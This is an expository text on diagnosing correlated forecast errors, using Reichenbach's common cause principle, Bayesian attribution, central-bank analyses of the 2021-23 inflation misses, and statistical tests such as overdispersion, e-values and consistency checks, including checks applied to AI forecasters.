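In a fourth, mixed case, the forecaster gets each event's probability right but misjudges the dependence between the outcomes. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a shock, in which each of ten events fails with probability 0.9. Without the shock, each fails with probability 0.163. Each event's overall chance of failure is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.163 = 0.2, so a forecaster who gives each an 80% chance of success is correct. If the forecaster also assumes that the events are independent, they will calculate a 0.008% chance that eight or more fail, when the true chance is 4.7%, about 600 times as high. An insurer who used that calculation to price a policy covering eight or more failures would charge far too little.

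Checking the forecasts separately can't show that the forecaster wrongly treated the events as independent, because over many periods 80% of them will still happen, as predicted. When eight events fail in one year, the failures are bad luck, but the forecaster is astonished because he underestimated how likely they were to fail together.

### Reichenbach's common cause principle

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed a general rule for inferring causes from correlations in *The Direction of Time* (1956). Suppose events A and B occur together more often than they would if they were independent, and neither causes the other. Then, according to Reichenbach, they have an earlier common cause C, which makes each of them more likely and satisfies

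P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C),

with a matching equation for cases where C does not occur. Anyone who already knows whether C occurred learns nothing more about B from A. Reichenbach's term for this is that C screens off A from B.

Reichenbach's example is a travelling theatre company whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) adds numbers. The food is bad on 10% of nights. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after bad food and 0.1 otherwise, so each is ill on 17% of nights. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on 2.9% of nights, but they are both ill on 7.3%. The illnesses are independent among the nights with bad food, and also among the other nights.

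On a night when both actors are ill, the probability that the food was bad is 0.064/0.073, or about 88%. In the remaining 12% of cases, they fell ill separately. Reichenbach's principle therefore supports inferring a kind of cause from a repeated correlation, but it can't establish that the cause was at work on a particular night. Similarly, an auditor with one bad batch of forecasts can't use the principle to establish that the misses had a shared cause.

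An auditor can use screening off to test a suspected common cause. If a recession is the suspected cause of many misses, the misses should be independent within recession years and within normal years. If they still cluster, something else links them. An earlier entry on the principle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two commuters who don't know each other but often skip the same train. Both dislike crowded trains and like dining cars. Knowing that the train is full doesn't remove the correlation, because both may still react to the missing dining car. Their choices become independent only when the auditor accounts for both causes.

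Philosophers have found several kinds of correlation without a common cause. In Elliott Sober's example, sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain have both risen for centuries. Defenders of Reichenbach's common cause principle reply that this year's sea level depends on last year's, so the yearly figures are not independent draws from one stable probability distribution. But this reply may also exclude Reichenbach's own example of actors falling ill, since an actor who is ill today is more likely to be ill tomorrow. Although sea levels and bread prices have no common cause, a forecaster who assumes that nothing ever changes will underestimate both year after year, and that assumption is a common cause of the errors.

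Overlapping events are another exception. A dart that lands in the inner circle of a target has also landed in the larger circle around it, and this needs no causal explanation. Forecasting questions often overlap in the same way. For example, inflation can't exceed 5% without also exceeding 4%. Defenders of the principle restrict it to distinct events, but they have trouble defining "distinct" when events overlap only partly.

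Nancy Cartwright imagined a factory whose process makes a useful chemical with probability 0.8, purely by chance, and releases a pollutant exactly when it succeeds. Once the process has started, the chemical and the pollutant appear together 80% of the time, but they would do so only 64% of the time if they were independent. Clark Glymour objected that no such factory exists. Still, the common cause principle isn't a universal law, because some measurements on pairs of quantum particles violate it. It remains good advice for wars and recessions, provided the auditor first rules out overlapping questions and common trends.

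### What a miss refutes

Finding a correlation between misses is easier than finding the false assumption behind it. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that scientists can only test hypotheses in groups, because deriving a prediction from a theory also requires assumptions about the instruments and the surroundings, among other things. If the prediction fails, at least one member of the group is false, but scientists can't tell which one by logic alone. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the argument to all knowledge, so philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem.

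The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* uses two planets to show that a failed prediction can come from a false assumption or from the theory itself. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the prediction, so astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun. But Vulcan didn't exist. The error was in Newton's theory, and Einstein's general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit.

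Larry Laudan objected that followers of Duhem and Quine draw dramatic conclusions from a modest point. It may be logically possible to save any belief by giving up others, but ordinary standards of good reasoning can still favour one revision over another. Quine's defenders answer that those standards are also beliefs and so open to revision. That may be a problem for a theory of knowledge, but someone auditing election forecasts can safely side with Laudan.

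Correlated misses can even make it easier to find the faulty assumption. A forecast of the oil price may rest on assumptions about an early end to the war, the state of the refineries and the weather, and a single miss could be due to any of them. If forecasts about refugees and two elections also fail, and the early end to the war is the only assumption all four share, then its being wrong would explain every miss. Keeping it would require a separate explanation for each. But the same four misses would occur if the war ran longer than anyone could have expected, so the auditor still has to judge whether the cause was a false premise or an unforeseeable shock.

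### Eight failures in ten

Bayes' theorem allows an auditor to make this comparison in numbers. Suppose a forecaster gives ten events an 80% chance each, and eight of them fail. The auditor considers three hypotheses and gives each a prior, a probability before seeing the results:

- The model is right and the outcomes are independent (prior 0.6).
- The model is right, and the 80% already includes a 5% chance of a shock in which each event fails with probability 0.9 (prior 0.3).
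- The forecasts rest on a false premise, and each event really has a 40% chance (prior 0.1).

There are 45 ways to choose which eight of the ten events fail. Under the first hypothesis, the chance of eight failures is 45 × 0.2⁸ × 0.8², or 0.00007. Under the second, nearly all of the chance comes from the shock, and it is about 0.05 × 45 × 0.9⁸ × 0.1² = 0.0097. Under the third it is 45 × 0.6⁸ × 0.4² = 0.121. Multiplying each figure by its prior and dividing by the total gives the posterior, the probability after seeing the results:

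| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of eight failures | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, independent | 0.6 | 0.00007 | 0.003 |
| Right, 5% shock | 0.3 | 0.0097 | 0.19 |
| False premise | 0.1 | 0.121 | 0.80 |

The false premise was initially the least likely hypothesis but became the most likely. A shock would explain eight failures slightly better than the false premise does, but there was only a 5% chance of a shock.

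Ordinary bad luck is out of the question for almost any prior. Even if the auditor starts with 0.9 for independence and divides the rest in the same proportions as before, its posterior is below 0.02. The choice between shock and false premise is much more sensitive. The results favour the false premise by a factor of about 12.5, so an auditor who thought a shock more than 12.5 times as likely to begin with would still favour the shock:

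| Prior for shock | Prior for false premise | Posterior for shock | Posterior for false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.92 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.24 |

The details of the hypotheses matter as much as the priors. With the original priors, if the premise had been only mildly wrong and the true chance was 60%, the shock would be the more likely explanation, at 0.72 against 0.26. If shocks instead came in one period out of five, not one out of twenty, the two explanations would be about equally likely. But a forecaster who claims that shocks are that common also implies that about 97.5% of the events in periods without a shock happen, since the overall chance must remain 80%. The auditor can check whether they did.

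A second batch of forecasts can settle the matter if it comes from a later period. Suppose the forecaster uses the same method to give ten new events an 80% chance, the old shock is over, and a new one again has a 5% chance. Starting from the posteriors of 0.003, 0.19 and 0.80, the auditor would now conclude:

| Failures in the second batch | Right, independent | Right, 5% shock | False premise |
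|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.003 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 6 | below 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.998 |

A second batch of questions is more informative if it comes from a later period than the first. Suppose the second batch also has eight failures. If it comes from a later period, the odds in favour of a false premise rise from about 4 to 1 to about 52 to 1, because bad luck would require a second shock, which is very unlikely. If it comes from the same period, one shock explains both batches and the odds fall to about 2.6 to 1.

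With this method, a shock can look like a false premise if it lasts until the second batch comes due, as a long war or recession may. Missing information that stays hidden is also hard to tell from a false premise, because both keep producing misses.

Some philosophers think this kind of calculation solves Duhem's problem, since it divides the blame between the assumptions. Strevens (2001), in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses*, argues that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against people who believe the problem has no solution, and he offers another Bayesian solution. The practical difficulty for an auditor is choosing the priors. Two auditors can agree on all the arithmetic and still blame different things because one started with a probability of 0.10 for a false premise and the other with 0.01. The second batch is valuable because it can bring their conclusions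 closer together.

### Bias, shock and noise

An auditor with records from many forecasters can use a different approach. Davies and Lahiri (1995), in *A new framework for analyzing survey forecasts using three-dimensional panel data*, divide each forecast error into three parts. For forecaster i, a target period t and a forecast made h months ahead,

error = bᵢ + sₜₕ + uᵢₜₕ.

The first term is the forecaster's individual bias, which stays the same in every period. The second is the common shock, the effect of all unexpected events between the forecast and the outcome, which is the same for every forecaster. The third is private noise, which differs from one forecast to the next.

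Suppose three people forecast inflation a year ahead, for three years. Their signed errors, in percentage points, are:

| Forecaster | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −0.6 | +0.8 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Ben | −1.1 | +0.6 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| Carla | −1.3 | +0.4 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Average | −1.0 | +0.6 | +0.4 | 0.0 |

The averages on the right estimate the biases, so Ana tends to be 0.3 points too high. The averages along the bottom estimate the shocks. In the first year, inflation was a point higher than people expected. The rest of each error is noise. Ana's bias and the first year's shock add up to an error of −0.7, and her actual error was −0.6, so the noise was +0.1.

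The split requires many forecasters and many target periods. Following shocks as they arrive also requires forecasts of the same target made at several different times. With only the first year's figures, nobody could tell whether all three forecasters had a bias of −1.0 or inflation had jumped. In practice, three years are far too few, because real shocks can't be counted on to add up to zero. Forecasts made a month apart for the same target are also affected by most of the same surprises.

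Even with enough data, the common shock is only the error that forecasters share in a given period. If the whole profession adopts a false premise for two years and then drops it, the formula counts the resulting errors as a shock. The split can separate one forecaster's habitual errors from the shared ones, but it doesn't show whether forecasters should have avoided the shared errors.

### Errors that agree because the outcome is the same

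Two forecasters who know nothing and have nothing in common will still have correlated errors if they answer the same questions. Forecasters with highly correlated errors therefore don't necessarily think alike.

Suppose each question has an outcome O, which is 1 or 0 with equal probability. Two forecasters pick their probabilities F₁ and F₂ at random, independently of each other and of the outcome, and each set of forecasts has standard deviation s. Their signed errors are F₁ − O and F₂ − O. The forecasts have no covariance with each other or with O, so the covariance of the errors is just the variance of O, which is 0.25. Each error has variance 0.25 + s². The correlation is therefore

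r = 0.25 / (0.25 + s²).

If the forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.2, the correlation between the two forecasters' errors, r, is 0.25/0.29, or 0.86. Both forecasters tend to be too low when the answer is yes and too high when it is no. Even if each tossed a separate coin and said 0% or 100%, the standard deviation would be 0.5 and r would still be 0.5, which is the lowest value possible for independent, uninformative forecasters on questions like these.

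The outcome is a common cause of the errors in Reichenbach's sense, and it screens them off from each other. An analyst can therefore check for other causes by separating the questions whose answer was yes from those whose answer was no. In this example, the correlation disappears within each group. If it remains in other cases, the forecasters have something else in common, which may be a false premise or a newspaper they all read. The same check is necessary when the forecasters are AI models.

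### The inflation misses of 2021 to 2023

Inflation forecasters made very large errors in the same direction after the pandemic, and central banks have published detailed breakdowns of those errors. UK inflation reached 11.1% in late 2022. According to the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), this was more than eight percentage points above the forecasts from mid-2021.

Central banks make conditional forecasts. They take some inputs, such as energy prices, from financial markets and feed them into a model of the economy. Afterwards, staff can rerun the model with the actual values of those inputs. The part of the miss that disappears is due to the inputs, and the rest is due to the model, the staff's judgement or other surprises. The Bank of England uses this method to attribute about half of the error at the peak to energy prices and most of the rest to other global factors.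 Interest rates also rose further than the forecasts had assumed, which offset part of the error.

*What explains recent errors in the inflation projections* (Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues, 2022), a European Central Bank study, examined forecasts made one quarter ahead. Inflation in the first quarter of 2022 was 2.0 percentage points higher than forecast the previous December, the largest such error since the projections began in 1998. Wrong inputs and the related errors in energy inflation accounted for 1.6 points of it. On average, errors in the inputs explained about three-quarters of the recent misses. *The 2021-24 inflation surge through the lens of the ECB-BASE model* (Angelini, Darracq Paries and Zimic, 2025), which used a different model, puts the error of the December 2021 projections at eight points by the end of 2022. It attributes about 70% of the inflation error to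 unexpected energy and food prices.

An input can itself rest on a false premise, so these shares do not measure the proportion of bad luck. ECB staff had long used only an oil price assumption because oil and gas prices moved closely together. In 2021 the two diverged, and by the last quarter wholesale gas prices were growing at an annual rate of 540%. The premise had been reasonable for years, and the surge was far outside anything since 2005, so it is hard to call ECB staff negligent for relying on it in 2021. It would have been negligent to keep using it for another few years, but they added separate assumptions for gas and electricity.

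The breakdown also depends on the model being tested. To calculate how much an input error contributed, staff multiply it by the model's estimate of how strongly that input affects inflation. If that estimate is too low, part of the error caused by energy prices is left unexplained. For gas and electricity, the 2022 analysis had the opposite problem. It measured their direct effect as whatever error in energy inflation remained after accounting for oil and the exchange rate. If suppliers passed higher prices on to households faster than in the model, the analysis counted the resulting error as an input error, although the fault was in the model. There were signs of this in some countries, where wholesale electricity prices reached consumers almost immediately, rather than after three to twelve months as they once had.

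In *An updated assessment of short-term inflation projections by Eurosystem and ECB staff*, Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues (2023) found that the share of the error that wrong inputs could not explain rose to 50% in the third quarter of 2022 and almost 100% in the fourth. By then the total error was much smaller, back to its usual size before the pandemic. The Bank of England's medium-term forecasts for inflation and wages were repeatedly too low after 2022, and the outside shocks could not fully explain why. Workers may have won higher pay to make up for higher prices, which then pushed prices up again, or firms and workers may have changed how they set prices and wages. These errors look more like the result of a false premise than the errors at the peak do, because they continued after the original shock had become public knowledge.

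Both central banks point out that other forecasters did about as badly. This is weaker evidence of bad luck than it seems, because they were all forecasting the same inflation, so their errors would have been correlated anyway, and they may have shared the same premises. The Bank of England also found that none of the several statistical models it compared with its own forecasts would have been more accurate over the past decade. But a model that is no more accurate can still give a better estimate of its uncertainty. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, tested models for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. Simple models, such as one that expects no change in inflation, were generally well calibrated. A more complex type, which uses many economic series at once, was overconfident and failed badly in the euro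 area during the surge. Both types faced the same shock, so the shock alone can't explain that failure.

Abiry, Hurley and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from forecast errors*, the technical companion to the Bank of England's report, warn that no single method is likely to give definitive answers. They list unavoidable shocks, wrong models, faulty inputs and poor judgement as possible sources of error. One of their methods tests directly for a false premise by checking whether forecast errors are related to anything the forecasters already knew. They shouldn't be if the model's relationships are right. Kanngiesser and Willems (2024), in *Forecast accuracy and efficiency at the Bank of England*, applied this test to forecasts made since 2011. They found that the forecasts had tended to underestimate how much real wage growth raises inflation, and had assumed too weak a link between inflation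 and the state of the economy. A shock can't easily produce such a pattern over more than a decade, and the Bank can correct the particular relationships in the model that the finding identifies.

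## Statistical tests for a common cause

A forecaster can be badly wrong about some subjects and still pass an ordinary audit, because unexpected hits on other subjects make up for the misses. Several statistical tests can uncover this, most of them by comparing the pattern of errors with the pattern that independent errors would produce.

### Six themes of ten questions

Suppose a forecaster gives 60 events a 70% chance each. There are ten events in each of six themes, and 42 of the 60 happen:

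| Theme | Expected hits | Actual hits | Expected minus actual | Squared difference / 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 7 | 10 | −3 | 4.29 |
| Trade | 7 | 9 | −2 | 1.90 |
| Technology | 7 | 10 | −3 | 4.29 |
| Energy | 7 | 3 | +4 | 7.62 |
| Sport | 7 | 9 | −2 | 1.90 |
| Migration | 7 | 1 | +6 | 17.14 |
| Total | 42 | 42 | 0 | 37.14 |

Only 4 of the 20 events in energy and migration happened, compared with 38 of the 40 in the other themes. An ordinary audit still shows perfect calibration because the overall hit rate is exactly 70%.

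The last column tests for overdispersion, meaning more variation between groups than independent outcomes would produce. If the forecaster is calibrated and the outcomes are independent, the number of hits in a theme has variance 10 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 2.1. The auditor squares each theme's difference, divides it by 2.1 and adds the results. The total approximately follows a chi-square distribution with six degrees of freedom, one for each theme, so it should be about 6. The probability of a total of 37.1 or more is about 2 in a million. Ten questions per theme is rather few for this approximation, but an exact binomial calculation gives nearly the same answer.

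The total also gives an estimate of the intraclass correlation r. Dividing 37.1 by 6 gives 6.2, which estimates the design effect, 1 + (n − 1)r, where n is the number of questions per theme. With n = 10, r is (6.2 − 1)/9, or about 0.58. The 60 forecasts therefore carry about as much information as ten independent ones.

When the forecasts differ, the auditor divides the square of each theme's summed signed errors by the sum of f(1 − f) over its forecasts f. A very low total across the themes is also suspicious, because it suggests negative correlation within them, as among candidates for the same post. For example, exactly seven hits in each of the six themes would give a total of zero, which independent outcomes would produce only about once in 2,800 records.

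A forecasting record can also pass overall and fail in parts when it is divided by something other than theme. Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, construct a forecaster who gives one of three outcomes (low, middle or high) a 50% chance and the other two 25% each, favouring each outcome equally often. Each outcome happens a third of the time over the whole record, which matches the average forecast, and the record also passes a second standard check. But when the forecaster gives the middle outcome a 50% chance, it happens 80% of the time.

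The overdispersion test needs only one round of results, but it can miss a false premise that causes errors in opposite directions. Someone who wrongly assumes that a war will end by spring will overrate some events in that theme and underrate others. With five of each, all forecast at 70%, the premise may produce five misses and five hits. A calibrated forecaster would get five or fewer hits out of ten about 15% of the time, and the theme adds only 1.9 to the total.

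The auditor can avoid this by rewording the questions so that "yes" is always the answer the premise favours. The forecasts for the five underrated events then become 30% that the event will not happen, and in each case it does happen. All ten signed errors are now positive, and the theme adds 11.9. If all the questions are already worded in the same direction, as with polls of Senate races, a sign test, which counts how many errors have the same sign, may be enough.

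### The beta-binomial model

The overdispersion test shows that independent outcomes with a 70% chance are a poor description of the record. The beta-binomial model offers a better one. It gives each theme a hidden probability of its own, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. Given that probability, the outcomes within the theme are independent. A beta distribution has two parameters, α and β, with

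mean = α/(α + β) and r = 1/(α + β + 1).

The ordinary binomial model is the limiting case in which r is zero and every theme has the same probability. With a mean of 0.7 and r = 0.58, α is about 0.51 and β about 0.22. Most themes then have a hidden probability close to 0 or 1, and the two models make very different predictions for a theme of ten questions:

| Hits out of ten | Binomial | Beta-binomial | Themes in the record |
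|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.01% | 14% | 1 |
| 2 or 3 | 1% | 8% | 1 |
| 4 to 6 | 34% | 12% | 0 |
| 7 to 9 | 62% | 22% | 2 |
| 10 | 3% | 43% | 2 |

The six results are about 270,000 times as likely under the beta-binomial model. This ratio slightly overstates the model's advantage, because the value of r comes from the same six results. It is also a rough estimate, since six themes provide only six draws from the beta distribution.

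### Correlating errors over time

A forecaster who answers similar questions every month gives the auditor much more data. The auditor can put the signed errors in a grid, with a row for each month and a column for each question, and calculate the correlation between each pair of columns. The same method works with a column for each forecaster. It works best on residuals, the errors that remain after subtracting any part already explained, such as a forecaster's average error.

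Detecting correlated misses requires many rounds of forecasts. With 24 months of data, the correlation between two questions' misses must exceed about 0.4 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Ten questions form 45 pairs, so about two pairs would pass that test by chance even if all the misses were unrelated.

When forecasters answer the same questions, their errors are measured against the same outcomes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 resolved yes-or-no questions to three AI models from different companies and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their signed errors. He concluded that the models were in effect a single oracle with some noise. But shared outcomes alone can produce a correlation that high, so separate correlations for the questions that resolved "yes" and those that resolved "no" would be better evidence.

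Residuals can also reveal a cause nobody was looking for. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked teams of copies of one AI model to estimate quantities, then subtracted the model's average error on each question. The remaining errors should have been unrelated, but for one model they correlated at 0.65 between teammates. The instructions had differed between runs, so teammates shared the effect of their version. When the researchers instead subtracted the average for each question and run, the correlations for all the models fell to between −0.01 and 0.03.

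### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub combined forecasts from many research groups for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Dudley and Eisenberg (2026), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, examined its forecasts of weekly cases from July 2020 to December 2022. They subtracted the observed numbers from the forecasts and correlated the residuals of pairs of models with at least a year of forecasts in common. The average correlation was about 0.60.

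Dudley and Eisenberg then used an algorithm to sort the models into groups with similar errors. With three groups, the average correlation within a group was 0.82, and with four it was 0.91. Correlations between groups were much weaker, and some were negative. They concluded that the hub contained only a few distinct families of models. Most models used similar methods and the same data on cases, hospital admissions and deaths.

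The figures for the groups are somewhat inflated, because an algorithm that puts highly correlated models together will raise the average correlation within groups even if there are no real families. The pairs also covered different periods, which produced some odd results. For example, one model's errors correlated positively with a second model's and negatively with a third's, although the second and third were strongly correlated with each other. The average of 0.60 doesn't depend on the grouping, but part of it must come from surprises in the epidemic that no model predicted.

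To show how much correlated errors weaken a combined forecast, Dudley and Eisenberg compared the hub's combined forecast with an ideal one. Their baseline was a naive forecast that repeats the latest observation. They calculated that 28 unbiased models with uncorrelated errors, each only 5% better than the baseline, would together be 97% better. The hub's actual combination of 28 models was only 34% better, even though its typical model was 13% better than the baseline. The best single model was 33% better, almost matching the combination.

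The 97% figure is wrong because Dudley and Eisenberg divided the error by 28. Averaging 28 independent errors divides their variance by 28, but divides their typical size by only √28, or about 5.3. The ideal combination would therefore have 0.95/5.3 = 0.18 of the baseline's error, an improvement of 82%, which is still far above 34%.

Correlation could account for the whole shortfall. If 28 unbiased models each have 87% of the baseline's error, and every two of them correlate at r, their average has

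0.87 × √[(1 + 27r)/28]

of the baseline's error. This equals the hub's 66% when r is about 0.56, which is close to the measured 0.60. The match is only suggestive, because the 0.60 is for forecasts of cases and the 34% is for forecasts of deaths. A bias that all the models shared would also have survived the averaging.

### Principal components and factor models

When there are too many columns of errors to compare in pairs, principal component analysis summarises all the correlations at once. It finds the weighted combination of the columns that varies most from round to round, then the combination that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The variance of each combination is its eigenvalue. If the analyst first scales every column to have variance 1, the eigenvalues add up to the number of columns.

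A large first eigenvalue suggests that one factor affects many questions. If every pair of ten columns has a correlation of 0.58, the first eigenvalue is 1 + 9 × 0.58 = 6.2 and the other nine are 0.42 each. The first eigenvalue equals the design effect in the six-theme example, and one combination of the columns accounts for 62% of the variance. With independent errors and unlimited data, every eigenvalue would be 1. With only 40 rounds of independent errors, chance usually raises the largest of ten to about 2, so the analyst needs to compare the observed eigenvalue with what independent errors would produce in a record of the same size.

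The weights show which questions the factor affects and in which direction. If the assumption about the war is the cause, the ceasefire and oil price questions get weights of opposite sign, so this method doesn't need reworded questions. It requires many rounds, so it can't be applied to 60 questions that each resolved once, and it may miss a crisis that affects only one round.

In the simplest factor model, each error is the sum of independent noise and a common factor multiplied by that question's sensitivity to it. A model with only one factor may attribute all the correlation between errors to that factor, even when there are other causes. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) applies a one-factor model to judges who rate the same items, and calls the assumption of a single factor "load-bearing and untestable". In its simulations, a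 test for a second factor affecting all the judges equally detected that factor only 6% of the time with 500 items, no more often than it raised false alarms. The detection rate rose to 16% with 2,000 items and 99% with 10,000.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test replaces the chi-square distribution with repeated shuffling. For the six-theme record, the auditor shuffles the 60 outcomes, deals ten to each theme and recalculates the total. After 10,000 shuffles, the estimated p-value is the share of totals that are at least 37.1. Every shuffle contains the same 42 hits, so only their spread across the themes varies. The test works for any measure of clustering, including a first eigenvalue.

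The shuffling must account for differences in difficulty. If one theme contains mostly hard questions, its misses will cluster even when the errors are independent, and unrestricted shuffling would make this clustering look like evidence of a common cause. Analysts usually group questions of similar difficulty into strata and shuffle errors only within each stratum.

Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, used data from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, to test whether forecasters' errors were correlated after accounting for question difficulty. Three forecasters answering the same question were all wrong 2.7 times as often as independence would predict. Some questions are harder than others, so they next compared the forecasters with a model that contained only question difficulty and individual accuracy. The project had assigned training at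 random, and forecasters with the same training shared no more errors than those with different training. Members of the same team, who could see one another's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as members of different teams (permutation test, p < 0.004).

This result points to shared information rather than shared methods, although people may not have joined teams at random. It comes from many forecasters answering one question. An auditor who examines one forecaster on many questions has to estimate each question's difficulty from another source, such as other forecasters' hit rates. That can hide a common cause. If the whole profession believed the same false premise, all the questions that depend on it would look hard, and shuffling within difficulty strata would remove the evidence.

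### Checking joint forecasts

Some forecasters make joint forecasts, usually as a set of equally likely scenarios. Meteorologists do this when they run a weather model many times with slightly different starting conditions. For a single quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, they check the scenarios with a rank histogram. They rank each day's actual temperature among that day's scenarios and count how often each rank occurs over many days. A calibrated forecast gives a flat histogram. If the scenarios are too similar, the actual temperature often falls outside them, and the histogram has high bars at both ends.

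Scenarios that cover many quantities have no natural order, so the analyst first needs a pre-rank function, which reduces each scenario, and the actual outcome, to a single number. The count of failures is a suitable number for the forecaster who gave each of ten events the right probability but wrongly treated them as independent. Eight or more failures are far more common than the forecaster's scenarios imply, so the actual outcome ranks highest too often and the histogram shows the mistake.

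In *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023) recommend using several simple pre-rank functions, each for one feature of the forecast, such as its average level, its spread or the dependence between quantities. More general functions keep more information, but their histograms are harder to interpret. In *Assessing the Calibration of High-Dimensional Ensemble Forecasts Using Rank Histograms*, Thorarinsdottir, Scheuerer and Heinz (2013) proposed two pre-rank functions for forecasts of many quantities. One averages an outcome's ranks across all the quantities, and the other measures how central the outcome is among the scenarios. They tested both on forecasts of how temperature would change over time at Berlin's Tegel airport.

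Copula calibration applies when the forecast is a full joint distribution. A copula is the part of such a distribution that describes how the quantities depend on one another, apart from how each behaves alone. In the check that Ziegel and Gneiting (2013), in *Copula Calibration*, introduced, the analyst does the following for each forecast:

1. Calculate the forecast probability that every quantity would be at or below its observed value.
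2. Calculate how likely the forecast made a result of step 1 that low or lower.
3. Plot the results of step 2 for all the forecasts in a histogram, which should be flat.

The histogram doesn't change if the analyst reorders the quantities or measures them on a different increasing scale.

*Calibrated Multivariate Distributional Regression with Pre-Rank Regularization* (2026) gives another example, a model whose forecasts are well calibrated for each quantity but show clear errors in histograms based on dependence and on principal components. But each period contributes only one rank, however many quantities the forecast covers, so one set of January predictions isn't enough to judge a forecaster with these histograms. A histogram can also be flat for one pre-rank function and uneven for another.

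### Testing while the results come in

An auditor who repeats an ordinary test every month will eventually find a significant result by chance. Sequential tests avoid this by treating the audit as a series of bets against the forecaster, with the auditor's winnings as the evidence. Statisticians call the result of each bet an e-value.

Take an auditor who starts with one unit of money and suspects that events forecast at 70% really have a 50% chance. After each hit, the auditor multiplies the money by 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, and after each miss by 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67. If the 70% is correct, the expected multiplier is

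0.7 × 0.71 + 0.3 × 1.67 = 1,

so the auditor can't expect to profit. The chance of ever reaching 100 units is then at most 1%, no matter how often the auditor looks. Starting with the energy theme, where three events happened and seven didn't, the money would grow to 13 units. But an auditor who began with elections, trade and technology would have lost nearly everything before reaching energy, because the forecaster was underconfident there.

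In their August 2026 study of inflation forecasts, Grob and colleagues use past results to estimate each month how the forecasts have been going wrong, then bet that the same fault will continue. This way, they don't have to choose one suspected fault in advance. They compared this method with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, an ordinary test of the whole period.

The two methods gave very different results for a dynamic factor model, which summarises many economic series with a few common factors. Its one-month forecasts for the United States overstated uncertainty in the 1990s, when the e-values reached about 10,000, and understated it in the early 2000s. These errors cancelled out over the full period, so the ordinary test gave a p-value of 0.97. For the euro area, the e-values stayed near 1 until late 2022 and then rose to about 10 million, while the ordinary test gave a p-value of 0.815.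 A sudden rise in the e-values shows when the model failed, which helps the auditor look for an event or a change in the economy at that time.

Sequential tests have weaknesses too. The American e-values fell in the early 2000s although the forecasts were still miscalibrated, because the miscalibration had changed direction and the bets were on the old one. The e-values also don't show the kind of miscalibration, so Grob and colleagues had to plot the errors as well. Forecasts a year ahead are harder to test because their periods overlap. The researchers split them into twelve series, each with forecasts a year apart, and averaged the results, which weakens the test. At longer horizons, the ordinary test gave strong evidence against a simple no-change forecast for the United States, while the e-values gave little.

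### Consistency checks

Some errors are visible before any question resolves. If a forecaster gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning and a 60% chance of not winning, at least one number must be wrong, because the two should add up to 100%. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested AI models with ten consistency rules, including this one. Two others are that different wordings of the same question should get the same answer, and that an event can't be more likely than something it implies.

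They measured each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For probabilities p of an event and q of its opposite, the profit in their simulated market is

−2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)].

Let p and q be the probabilities a model gives to an event and its opposite. The inconsistency score is zero if p and q add up to 1, and about 0.01 if they are 50% and 60%. A model failed the check if its score was above 0.01. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed on more than half of such pairs.

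More consistent models also tended to be more accurate, but the strength and direction of this relationship varied by rule. On questions from prediction markets, violations of a rule about conditional probabilities correlated at 0.92 with the Brier score. On questions based on news articles, violations of the rule about opposites correlated at −0.36 with the Brier score, so models that broke the rule more often tended to be slightly more accurate. A forecaster can also pass several of the checks by always answering 50%.

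Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used a more complete check based on de Finetti's theorem that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no combination of bets against it guarantees a profit. They had AI models forecast stock returns and calculated the largest guaranteed profit from betting against each model's forecasts. This profit varied about a hundredfold among 15 models, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. They stress that coherent forecasts aren't necessarily accurate. For example, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent.

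A model that is consistent but false therefore passes a consistency check. The forecaster who believed that a metal's crystal form makes no difference gave white tin and grey tin the same 90%, which is consistent with that belief. Someone who assumes peace can give low probabilities to refugees, high oil prices and cancelled exports without contradiction. An inconsistent forecast may even be a sign that the forecaster has noticed evidence against the premise. If the forecaster then adjusts it to fit the others, the false premise distorts that forecast too.

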